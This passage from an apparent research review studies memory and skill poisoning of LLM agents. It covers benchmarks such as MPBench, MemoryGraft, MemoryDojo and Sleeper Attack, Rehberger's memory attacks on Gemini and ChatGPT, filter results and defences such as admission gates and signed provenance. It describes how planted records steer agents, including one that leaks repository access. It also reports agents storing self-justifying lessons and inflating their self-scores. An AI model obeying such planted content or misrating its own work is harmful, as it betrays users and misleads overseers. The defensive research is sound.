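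Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES saves information more freely and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads a memory snapshot into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned record is always in the model's context. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool, which leaves many poisoned records unread.

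Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to remember more, to do better on long tasks, are easier to poison. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of two agents that differ in several ways, and MPBench doesn't measure how much either one gains from its memory. The tests also simplified how email, Slack messages and web pages reach an agent. A deployed agent would fetch this material with a tool, but the tests supplied it in a labelled block with an instruction to treat it as untrusted.

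### What prompt-injection filters missed

Hostile text usually arrives in the same way as a prompt injection, so an operator might expect existing filters to catch it. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters, separating attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, from attacks that looked like ordinary content. The second group consisted of false facts, false records of success and harmful steps in skills.

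| Filter | Caught, with recognisable signs | Caught, ordinary-looking | False alarms on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

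PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its judge, did best of the unmodified filters but still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Retraining on memory-poisoning examples helped two filters. PIGuard's detection of ordinary-looking attacks rose from 18% to 47%, and CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms. Dash and colleagues say that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, which is too pessimistic about these two, but every filter still missed most of the ordinary-looking attacks.

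False procedures are hard to detect because they can look exactly like true ones. A filter that searches for suspicious wording will miss a calm, well-written paragraph that gives the wrong web address for resetting a password. To catch the error, a system would need the right address, or at least information about whether the source had authority to specify one. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking proposed records before they enter the store.

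### MemoryGraft: a false record of success

An attacker can exploit the experience-following property by planting a false record of a past success, because the agent will tend to copy the execution in that record. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested such an attack on Data Interpreter, an agent in the MetaGPT framework that analyses data by writing and running code, with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

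The attack began with a document that looked like ordinary project notes and contained code. The agent ran the code, which created an experience store with 110 records and saved it where later sessions would use it. Of these records, 100 described sound ways of doing common tasks, such as cleaning data or checking a model. The other 10 (9.1%) recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, and presented them as safe methods that had worked before.

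Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 queries about everyday data work. For each query, the agent searched the store in two ways, once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning. It kept the top three results from each search and merged the two lists, which left an average of four records per query after removing duplicates. Over all 12 queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were poisoned:

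23/48 = 47.9%.

A random selection of 48 records would have included about four poisoned ones. The attack did much better than chance because the poisoned records were written to resemble common requests. Merging the two searches also helped the attack, since a record needed to rank highly in only one of them. An agent can therefore see poisoned records far more often than their share of the store would suggest.

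But the 47.9% figure measures retrieval, not harmful action. Srivastava and He write that the poisoned records led the agent to adopt unsafe shortcuts, though they don't report how often. They also wrote all 12 queries by hand, and a different set might have produced a very different percentage.

The write stage was unusually favourable to the attacker as well. The agent had to execute code it found in a document, and that code built the entire store, including the 100 harmless records. An attacker who can get an agent to run arbitrary code already has more direct ways to do damage. Srivastava and He acknowledge that their attacker also knew which files the agent would read. MemoryGraft is therefore good evidence that a few well-placed records can dominate a search, but it shows little about how easily an outsider could add them to a store. As a defence, Srivastava and He propose that agents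 sign the records that come from their own experience.

### MemoryDojo: what happens over many sessions

MPBench checks one later session. Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to follow a poisoned record through a series of tasks as the agent's memory keeps changing. MemoryDojo contains 155 such series. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one area (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four areas, with up to 60 sessions in a series. The remaining 31 use the mixed tasks but first fill the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation.

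The attacker adds hostile text to a single tool result and does nothing else. After each session, the memory system processes it as usual. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model. The table gives the results when all the tasks came from one area.

| Memory system | Stored some of the hostile content | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Carried out the attacker's aim, share of later tasks | Did so at least once, share of series |
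|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Yang and colleagues call the second column of percentages the "retrieval success rate". It counts retrieval alone and isn't comparable with the MPBench rate of the same name.

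Four of the five systems stored the hostile content almost every time, so they differed in what they later returned. A-MEM searches notes of whole sessions, and Memora can follow links from a fact back to the original episode. Both tend to return the hostile text. Graphiti also stores whole episodes but returns short statements about how things are related. In one banking series, it stored an exact copy of the hostile text, but the statements it returned left that text out. Mem0 extracts facts with a language model and often lost the content when writing to memory.

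When an agent retrieved hostile content, it carried out the attacker's aim in only about 23% of tasks with four of the systems and 14% with Mem0.

Yang and colleagues also had another model refine the hostile text for each memory system using feedback from practice runs, as a determined attacker might. The share of later tasks affected rose to 44.0% for A-MEM and 46.3% for Letta, but only to 9.3% for Graphiti. With the original texts, agents carried out the attacker's aim more often in the session where they first read the text than in an average later task. The refined texts reversed this pattern for all five systems. For Graphiti, the rates were 4.3% in the first session and 9.3% afterwards. Testing only the first session would have made Graphiti's refined texts look less dangerous than the originals, which succeeded in that session in 23.1% of cases.

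The hostile content also spread within the store, as honest errors do, when agents acted on it and then saved accounts of those tasks. With the original texts, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained hostile content included one of these later copies, compared with 37% to 63% with the refined texts.

A well-filled memory reduced the danger. In the series that began with about 50 harmless conversations, agents carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Letta never did so, probably because its existing memories affected what it summarised and kept readily accessible. But Memora did so at least once in 45.2% of the series. Even a low rate per task can add up to a substantial risk for an agent that someone uses every day. The results also suggest that new agents may be easier targets than established ones, since a poisoned record has little to compete with in an empty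 store.

### Session context, memory and skills compared

Hostile content can also persist outside a memory store, either in the session context (the running conversation that the model receives with each new request) or in a library of skills. Li and colleagues compared these possibilities under the name Sleeper Attack. The attacker plants something during one request, and it takes effect during a later, harmless one.

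The 1,896 test cases come from 474 attack scenarios, each adapted to four settings: session context, memory, skills and a direct attack that had to succeed within a single request. A language model simulated the 330 tools, and fixed rules checked whether the agent had taken the specified harmful actions in the right order and with the right details. The table gives the average attack success rate over seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

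| What the attacker plants | Direct attack | Session context | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction that stays dormant | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for missing details, then misuse them | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Resistance to direct attacks was a poor predictor of later behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a dormant instruction in 6.2% of direct attacks, but in 92.6% of cases when the instruction had entered a skill.

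In the attacks where the agent asks for missing details, the user's later request can be harmless. In one simulated case, a user asked about coffee shops, and a note in a location-finding skill caused the agent to ask for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator. When the user supplied them, the agent gave the collaborator access to the repository and then listed the coffee shops. The user provided accurate information but never asked the agent to share anything.

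False information worked best overall, probably because the agent can follow the user's request and still cause harm. In a simulated online shop, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product. The agent called the right tool but supplied a product number the attacker had planted, so the request applied to the wrong item.

False information was most effective in the session context, where the text stays in the conversation and skips the write stage. In memory and skills, the agent wrote the false information in 68.0% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 73.2% of those. The session context lost its advantage in longer conversations. When Li and colleagues added harmless requests until the conversation reached 20 interactions, the attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% in session context, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills.

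Stored content also gives an attacker more than one chance. Li and colleagues studied cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a dormant instruction to memory. Whenever the first attempt failed, they tried again in a new session. The share of cases with at least one success rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. For instructions saved in skills, it rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

The comparison doesn't cleanly measure how dangerous each kind of storage is, because Li and colleagues used a separate template for each combination of attack and storage, which changed the wording as well as the location. The simulated tools may also have behaved more conveniently than real ones. To check this, they repeated the attacks in OpenCode, a working programming agent, with real files, databases and web requests in isolated test environments. Over 150 tasks, the attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time with Qwen3.5-Plus and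 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the effect doesn't depend on simulated tools.

### Demonstrations and attacks seen in use

Researchers have also poisoned the memory of commercial products. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes trying to use a document to change what Google's Gemini had stored about its user. Gemini generally did not call certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted material, but Rehberger got around this restriction by delaying the call. According to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, he planted long-term memories that would be present in all future sessions.

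Techzine reports that Rehberger had earlier made ChatGPT record that its user was 102 years old. These demonstrations by a researcher show that the products were vulnerable at the time, but they are not evidence that criminals used the same methods against anyone.

Microsoft's own products have had related problems. In 2026 the company published a hypothetical scenario that it says reflects patterns seen in real research, and it credits Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror with the vulnerability reports behind it. In the scenario, an assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation causes the assistant to update its memory, and the attacker starts to receive the user's schedule.

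Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, often appears in lists of such cases. Dash and colleagues' list of real-world incidents includes a 2025 report on Bedrock by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Such a report is not by itself evidence that anyone attacked a Bedrock customer.

The clearest evidence of attempts to manipulate assistants' memory outside the laboratory comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt written by the company, which includes instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

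These figures count attempts and don't show how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. The method also falls outside the threat that MPBench tests, because the text reaches the assistant as the user's own prompt. A memory system that treats everything that appears to come from its user as trusted would have no basis for rejecting it.

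## Deciding what may enter the store

Many of the agents in these attacks stored whatever the model judged worth keeping, and the stored text could affect the next task at once. A safer design treats each proposed record as a candidate, which has no effect on later tasks until it passes an admission check. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues express this as a rule for changing an agent's stored state z when the agent proposes an update û:

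zₜ₊₁ = Apply(zₜ, ûₜ) if Gate(ûₜ; vₜ, pₜ, ρₜ) = 1,
zₜ₊₁ = zₜ otherwise.

Here v summarises the evidence that the update is sound, p records where it came from and on whose authority, and ρ is its scope. The store changes only if the gate returns 1. The gate can be an automatic test, a user's approval, a company policy or some combination.

The formula covers four decisions. Suppose the accounting firm's agent reads an invoice with new bank details for a supplier, and the payment goes through.

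1. Proposal determines what part of the run becomes a candidate. It could be "pay this supplier at the new account" or the much broader "take bank details from the latest invoice".
2. Validation asks whether the evidence supports the candidate beyond the case that produced it. The payment shows that the account exists, but not that it belongs to the supplier.
3. Authorisation asks who may make this change. An invoice shouldn't be able to change payment instructions by itself, even if its details are correct.
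4. Scoping determines where the record applies. This one should at most cover one client's payments to one supplier.

Zhou and colleagues say that products often combine these decisions. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) likewise treat authority, scope and provenance as separate properties of a stored item. They classified 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving that state than to governing it.

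Once admitted, a record becomes active, meaning the agent may retrieve it. If new evidence appears, the owner may revise the record, quarantine it (keep it but block its use during an investigation) or retire it from use. A revision is also an update, so the new wording should start again as a candidate. Otherwise an attacker could get a harmless record admitted and then change it. After admission, GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, still checks a stored fact about a codebase against the current code before using it, and it retires facts that go unused. Retiring a record doesn't undo its earlier effects, and reversing those effects requires a rollback.

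### The self-confirmation trap

The easiest evidence to get for a candidate is the agent's own opinion of it. However, agents tend to overrate their failed runs and can draw lessons that justify their mistakes. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this the self-confirmation trap in *Beyond Self-Reflection*. In their example, an airline forbids customers to pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to do so, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did things in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder the steps and try the forbidden payment again.

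A lesson counts as a trap only if it recommends or justifies an error already present in the run, so an accurate account of a failure doesn't count. Zhu and colleagues had three people label lessons from simulated retail customer service, without telling them which method had produced each one. When an agent reflected on a single run and stored its conclusions directly, 22% of the lessons were traps.

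Agents that write their own acceptance tests have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which agents' self-assigned scores stayed near perfect while their performance on hidden tests stayed low or got worse. Adding an external audit improved the results for all six models.

### Requiring reviewers to agree

Zhu and colleagues propose a consensus gate in a method called EDV (Execute-Distill-Verify). Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four runs, along with the task's rules and the tools' feedback, and writes candidate lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and a single rejection keeps it out of the store. None of the models sees the correct answers.

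EDV reduced the share of traps to 5%, versus 11% for the next best method, which drew its lessons from four runs by one model. To isolate the effect of the votes, Zhu and colleagues applied several rules to the same pool of candidates, which people had labelled as correct or incorrect.

| Admission rule | Share of candidates kept | Share of kept lessons that were correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
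|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Reviewer B approves | 76.8% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Both approve | 68.0% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Random choice of the same number | 68.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 32.0% |

Of 100 candidates, 80 would be correct and 20 wrong. Requiring both approvals would reject about 18 of the wrong ones, but also about 14 of the correct ones.

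A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Reviewer A approved 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B approved 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve about 13% (0.40 × 0.32), close to the actual figure of 12%. So these two models showed little tendency to make the same mistakes, unlike the judges in Asadolahi and colleagues' study, which tended to overrate the same answers. It may have helped that the reviewers could consult four runs and the task's rules. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in the pool, so these rates could be imprecise.

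The full EDV method raised success on new customer-service tasks to 85.1%, compared with 76.4% without memory and 81.1% for the best alternative. Better candidate lessons seem to have contributed more to this gain than the votes on which to admit. On retail tasks that the agents had already attempted while building the store, success was 82.2% without memory, 87.1% with EDV's unreviewed lessons and 88.6% with the reviewed ones. Adding a similar vote to the best alternative raised its score by only 0.4 points.

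Keeping out a particular bad lesson can still matter a lot. Zhu and colleagues selected new retail tasks for which the agent retrieved a confirmed trap, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the trap in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Without it, the error rate fell to 30% and success rose to 55%. When the lesson was corrected instead, the error rate was 20% and success was 65%. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often traps do damage, but they do show that following a condensed lesson sometimes makes an agent perform worse.

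The EDV reviewers read evidence from past runs without testing the lesson in a new one. They also attempted the tasks themselves, so they may defend their own mistakes. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more independent judge, which inspects the results directly and has no access to the acting agent's reasoning or memory. The acting agent then writes the lesson itself, so the judge has confirmed that the task succeeded but not that the lesson explains why. With memory built this way, the system fully solved 35 of 82 desktop-software tasks, up from 31, and 34 of 67 tasks on a second benchmark, up from 33. These gains reflect the practice tasks and the memory as well as the judge.

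### Running the task again

One direct way to test a candidate record is to compare the agent's answers with and without it. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for an agent that forecasts real events, such as the winner of a football match. The agent answered 500 questions over ten weeks, each once with its stored experience and once without. It raised the weight of records that had helped and lowered the weight of those that had hurt. It then took the worst 30% of its answers in each batch, wrote a candidate record from each, and answered the question again with the candidate in the prompt. It stored the candidate only if the new answer scored better.

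The score was the Brier score,

BS = Σₖ (p̂ₖ − yₖ)²,

where p̂ₖ is the probability that the agent gave to outcome k, and yₖ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Zhang and colleagues say they admit a record only after a statistically significant improvement, but their published algorithm requires only a better score on one rerun of one question, and their settings list a minimum improvement of 0.05. A single rerun can't establish statistical significance. If an agent raises its forecast for the eventual winner of a match from 60% to 64%, its score improves from 0.32 to 0.26, which is enough to pass. Ordinary variation between runs could produce a change of that size. The question has also been settled by the time of the rerun, so a candidate record that happens to favour the known winner would pass even if its advice were poor.

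The admission test missed at least one poor record, which contained an instruction to find the text of a speech when the task was to predict the speech's outcome. Monitoring after admission caught the mistake. The agent's forecasts were worse when it used the record, and the record's weight fell over the following weeks.

Live-Evo lowered GPT-4.1-mini's average Brier score from 0.19 without memory to 0.14, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 20.8% improvement, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. The gains were only 3.0% to 4.5% with GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B. It's unclear how much the admission rule contributed because Zhang and colleagues never tested the system without it, though they removed four other parts in turn, including the changing weights.

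Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, rerun a single decision instead of a whole task. In their system, Anchor, the agent picks up to five important steps from a finished run, writes a candidate lesson about each, and labels the action it took there as good or bad. Anchor then presents the model with the same situation with and without the lesson, and compares the probabilities the model gives to its possible next actions. Anchor admits a lesson only if it changes these probabilities by more than a set amount and in the right direction. A lesson from a good action must make that action more likely and leave it as the model's first choice. A lesson from a bad action must make that action less likely or cause the model to prefer another.

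Most of the 2,785 candidate lessons from simulated household chores barely changed the model's choice of action. Some of those that did made good actions less likely or bad ones more likely. On new chores, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 96.3% of the time with Anchor, compared with 92.5% for the strongest of ten other methods. It also kept 41% fewer records than it would have without a filter. Testing the direction of the change raised success by 28.6% in relative terms, compared with admitting every lesson that had a large enough effect.

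Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much good or harm a weak lesson can do at one decision. Let M be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Let B be the difference in value between the best and worst available actions. The lesson can change the expected value of the decision by at most

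B √(2 ln 2 · M).

Anchor's threshold for lessons from good actions is M = 0.05, and at that value the limit is about 26% of B. This is a worst case, but it means a lesson too weak for Anchor to admit could still matter when one of the actions is disastrous.

In practice, Anchor compares only the opening of each action. For household chores it uses the first token, a word or part of a word, so it may not distinguish putting a plate in the sink from putting it in the bin. The labels "good" and "bad" also come from the agent. Anchor tests whether a lesson has its intended effect, so a lesson that encourages a bad action will pass if the agent has wrongly labeled that action as good.

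### Counting what a record breaks

Even a test on many tasks can mislead if it reports only the average. Zhou and colleagues use two measures that separate gains from losses. They define them for changes to the software around an agent, but the same measures work for stored records. Take a fixed set of test cases and run the agent on each one with the old store and with the new one:

F⁺ = newly solved cases / all cases
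F⁻ = newly failed cases / all cases

The change in the success rate is F⁺ − F⁻.

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 cases with its current store. A new record lets it solve 8 cases it used to fail, but causes it to fail 5 that it used to solve. F⁺ is 8%, F⁻ is 5%, and the agent now solves 63 cases. A gate that checks only the average would admit the record for its gain of 3 points, even if all 5 new failures involved refunds. In that case, the owner could block the record for refunds and admit it for other tasks.

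The gain might also be luck, because an agent's results vary between runs even when its store stays the same. If the record had no effect and each of the 13 changed cases was equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least as favourable as 8 to 5 would occur about 29% of the time. Repeating each case several times would help separate real gains and losses from noise.

### How a good score can admit a bad lesson

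Success on a task is weak evidence for the lesson an agent draws from it. The agent may have succeeded despite the step it now recommends, or because conditions happened to suit it. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a design for robot-controlling agents that stores knowledge only after checking the outcome. According to the paper, a strategy that works after one retry may have exploited a favourable starting state. Ding and colleagues similarly describe an agent that learns a skill from one success and repeats it in a situation where the skill no longer fits.

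A lesson can also be harmful in a way that the test doesn't measure. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 1,030 runs by software agents in which 170 of the resulting patches passed the available functional tests but had security faults. Some left out protections and others introduced new vulnerabilities. Review by language models didn't reliably catch these faults. An agent that learned from those patches would record each unsafe method as a success.

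Rerunning the tasks can even favour a harmful shortcut. Suppose an agent following a candidate lesson skips the identity check before changing a customer's address. If every test customer is genuine, this saves time and causes no failures, so F⁺ may rise while F⁻ stays at zero. The gate then admits a rule that would let a thief redirect someone's parcels. An attacker could likewise combine useful advice with a harmful instruction that applies only in situations the tests leave out. To catch such lessons, the test set needs cases where the shortcut does damage, or the gate needs a fixed rule that no score can override, such as a ban on removing identity checks.

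### Human approval

People can judge some things that tests leave out, such as what the user wanted and whether a source had the authority to change a rule, but few research systems use human judgement. Of the 108 methods for self-improving coding agents that Zhou and colleagues examined, 99 built or selected updates using the results of running code, 43 used judgements by models and 5 used human judgements.

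Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent, proposes memories and skills from past sessions but applies them only with the user's approval. Claude Code, by contrast, saves its notes without prior user review, so a bad note can affect later work before anyone reads it.

Approval works only if the reviewer has the information to judge the proposal. Unlike the simulated reviewer in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a user who sees the proposed note "send invoices through the new portal" has no answer key and may not know whether the portal is genuine. The note would be easier to assess if it came with its source and the run that produced it. The reviewer also needs the right authority. An employee can approve a preference for their own assistant, but that approval shouldn't make it a rule for the whole company.

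### Microsoft's checks on memory writes

Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for email, documents and other office work, uses Microsoft's prompt-injection classifiers to inspect content and remove malicious input before writing anything to memory. Microsoft also says it designed Copilot to run a check called Task Adherence on every explicit memory write. This check looks for tool calls that don't match what the user intended, such as a call to save a new rule when the user only asked for a summary. Organisations can set policies on whether Copilot may use memory for personalisation.

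Task Adherence addresses whether a memory is authorised more than whether it is true. If it works as Microsoft describes, it could stop instructions in a document from making Copilot remember something. It would do less against a false claim that the user believes and asks Copilot to save. Microsoft claims this protection only for explicit writes, so it isn't clear whether the check also covers memories that Copilot forms in the background.

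These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or results from attacks. The filters in MPBench missed most of the ordinary-looking hostile text, so the presence of a classifier is little evidence of how much it stops. In its design principles, Microsoft goes further than the checks it describes. It recommends that systems establish the user's intent and the content's origin before storing a memory, and that they enforce access limits with ordinary software instead of instructions to the model.

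### When stricter checks are worth the cost

A check costs computation or a person's time, and it delays lessons that could already be helping. Zhou and colleagues spread the cost of creating and checking an update over the number of times N that the agent uses it:

average cost per use = C_evolve / N + C_use.

C_evolve measures the resources used once to produce, test and select the update, and C_use measures the resources used each time the agent runs with it. A resource-intensive test may therefore be reasonable for a procedure an agent follows every day, but not for a note it will need only twice.

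The methods differ widely in how much computation and human time they need. EDV's votes added about 6% to the tokens needed to build its store. Live-Evo ran each question twice to adjust its weights, and its admission test then added another run for 30% of the questions. Anchor only asks the model to score possible actions, without carrying them out. On an online-shopping benchmark, it used about 34% fewer tokens in total than ReasoningBank, a memory method without such a test. Human review takes more of people's time, which is the hardest resource to scale.

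Review also rejects some correct lessons. In EDV's pool, reviewer A alone would keep out 12 wrong lessons in every 100 candidates and lose 8 correct ones. Requiring reviewer B's approval as well would keep out about 5.6 more wrong lessons but lose about 6.4 more correct ones. Even without counting the resources the review uses, adding the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong lesson does at least 1.14 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is very likely true of advice about where to send money, but it may not be true of advice about formatting a report.

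The harm from admitting too much takes longer to appear. *Hippo* (2026) reports experiments in which existing memory systems improved performance at first, but did worse than no memory as their stores grew. An owner who judges a permissive gate by its first few weeks may miss this decline.

Zhou and colleagues recommend setting the threshold according to how much damage a bad update could do. A fact about one codebase can enter with little evidence if it applies only there and the agent checks it again before use. A change to a tool may need tests on unseen tasks and a way to reverse it. Limiting where an update applies can therefore make up for some missing evidence. A company could let a new lesson apply to one user's low-risk tasks, where mistakes are easy to correct, and require further tests and approval from someone more senior before it reaches anyone else.

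## Recording where each update came from

A reviewer can weigh the source and evidence behind a proposed record only if the system saved them. The system must also keep them after the review, because someone investigating a bad action months later will need to know where the rule that led to it came from.

### What a provenance record contains

Suppose a developer, Priya, asks a programming agent to fix failing tests. The repository's testing guide recommends running the database migrations (scripts that update the database's structure) before the tests. The tests fail without the migrations and pass with them. The agent writes the lesson "Run the database migrations before the tests", and Tom, who maintains the repository, approves it. A useful provenance record would have ten fields.

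| Field | Value for this lesson |
|---|---|
| Content hash | A short fingerprint calculated from the lesson's exact text |
| Author | The programming agent, with its model and software version |
| Principal | Priya, on whose behalf the agent was working |
| Source channel | A file in the repository and the output of the test runner |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Parent records | The testing guide, as it stood in one saved version of the repository, and the logs of both test runs |
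| Transformation | The agent condensed the guide and the logs into one rule, using version 3 of its lesson-writing prompt |
| Evidence for admission | The tests failed without the migrations and passed with them, with no other change |
| Approver | Tom |
| Version | 1, with no predecessor |

Neither the agent nor Priya wrote the guide. An outside contributor may have added the sentence about migrations, and an investigator could find that out only if the record identifies the exact version of the file.

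Existing designs keep different parts of this information. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that stores four fields with each memory: the agent that created it, the protocol it arrived through, that agent's trust score at the time and a history of changes. These fields would identify the agent that wrote the migrations lesson, but not the guide or the test runs it was based on. The example record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) goes further back, linking a memory to the user's original request, the planning step, the tool call and the permission that allowed the write.

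A hash of a record's text does not detect changes to the record's settings. For example, raising a record's retrieval weight can make an agent follow it more often, even though the text stays the same. The system in *MutMem* (2026) therefore signs changes to retrieval weights.

The approver field is reliable only if the agent cannot fill it in. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines write authorisation as a check the system makes under its own policy, not a flag the writer sets. In the example, the memory system should add Tom's name only after he approves the lesson from his own account.

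### The same lesson in W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a standard called PROV in 2013 for describing and exchanging provenance. Its data model has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file. The testing guide, the two test logs and the lesson are entities.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. The test runs and the writing of the lesson are activities.
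- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. In PROV the term covers people and organisations as well as software, so Priya, Tom and the programming agent all count.

PROV connects these items through relations. The writing activity used the guide and the logs to generate the lesson, which derives from both sources. The programming agent acted on Priya's behalf. If the agent later corrects the lesson's wording, PROV can describe the new version as a revision of the old one.

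Lin and colleagues suggest PROV as a standard format for this kind of information. However, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that PROV has no relation for one item supporting or contradicting another. A derivation link means only that the lesson's content came from the guide, so the link would be the same if the agent had misread the guide.

### Four separate claims

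It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims about a stored record for evidence of another:

- Nobody has altered the record since the system saved it.
- A known party wrote it.
- The system knows which inputs went into it.
- Its content is correct.

The migrations lesson could meet the first three conditions and still be wrong. Perhaps the tests failed at first because the database was still starting up, and passed once it was ready. The agent would then have written a false lesson, even though its sources were fully documented and nobody had tampered with it.

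### Hashes, codes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text changes the hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. If Priya keeps a copy of the lesson's hash, she can later check that nobody has altered the lesson. But anyone can calculate a hash, so an intruder who can edit both the lesson and its stored hash can replace them together. The hash reliably reveals tampering only if it is stored where the intruder can't edit it.

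A message authentication code, or MAC, solves this problem by including a secret key in the calculation. An intruder without the key can't produce a valid code for the altered lesson. A valid MAC is therefore evidence that the record is unaltered and that someone with the key wrote it. If five agents share the key, the MAC doesn't identify which of them wrote the record.

With a digital signature, the author signs a record using a private key, and anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. A valid signature is evidence that the record is unaltered and that a known party wrote it, as long as only that party can use the private key. Unlike a MAC, a signature lets an outside auditor check records without being able to forge them.

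These methods protect single records, and an intruder could still delete a record along with its signature. An append-only log guards against this by keeping every entry in order. In one common design, a hash chain, each entry eⱼ gets a link

ℓⱼ = H(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Altering, deleting or moving an entry changes every later link. Whoever controls the log could recalculate all the links after an edit, so someone else needs to hold or sign the latest one. In the scheme described in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a server signs both the start of the chain and its final link. A Merkle log arranges the hashes in a tree instead, which lets a checker confirm that the log contains a record without reading the whole log.

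A log can't show events it never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its activity. That log exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the testers introduced, while a log kept outside the software exposed all of them. For the migrations lesson, the test runner's log would therefore be better evidence than the agent's account of the two runs.

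*Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. Such protection cannot by itself establish that a record lists all of its inputs or that its content is correct. A signature can protect the list of inputs from later changes, but the list may have been incomplete when the author signed it.

### MemoryGraft's proposed signatures

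Srivastava and He proposed a signature scheme to stop their own attack, which fills an agent's store with false records of success. The agent would keep a private key in a secure enclave, an isolated area that other software can't read. After the agent completes a task q with execution R_q, and the environment confirms that the task succeeded, the agent would store the signature

σ = Sign(H(q ‖ R_q), K_priv)

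with the record. Before using a retrieved record, the agent would check its signature and discard the record if the check failed. This would reject anything written into the store by an outsider without access to the key. Srivastava and He did not test the scheme.

An enclave stops an attacker from copying the key, but it may not stop software with the agent's permissions from requesting signatures. In MemoryGraft, the agent runs code from the attacker's document, and that code might be able to request signatures. To prevent this, the signing software would have to verify independently that the agent had completed a real task.

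The scheme is weaker still against an attacker who misleads the agent. Suppose the agent follows an attacker's guide that recommends skipping data validation, and the environment accepts the resulting report. The agent then signs an accurate record of a harmful procedure. The only safeguard left is the environment's test of success, which can easily miss a skipped check.

The signature also covers only the task and the execution. Someone with write access to the storage could restore a signed record that the owner had deleted, or copy one client's record into another client's store, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the signature would need to cover the record's version and scope, and the agent would need a current list of valid records.

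Srivastava and He also suggest scoring each retrieved plan for signs that it breaks safety rules, such as skipping validation, and withholding plans that score too high. This might catch some harmful records that the agent had signed, but they didn't test it either.

### MemLineage

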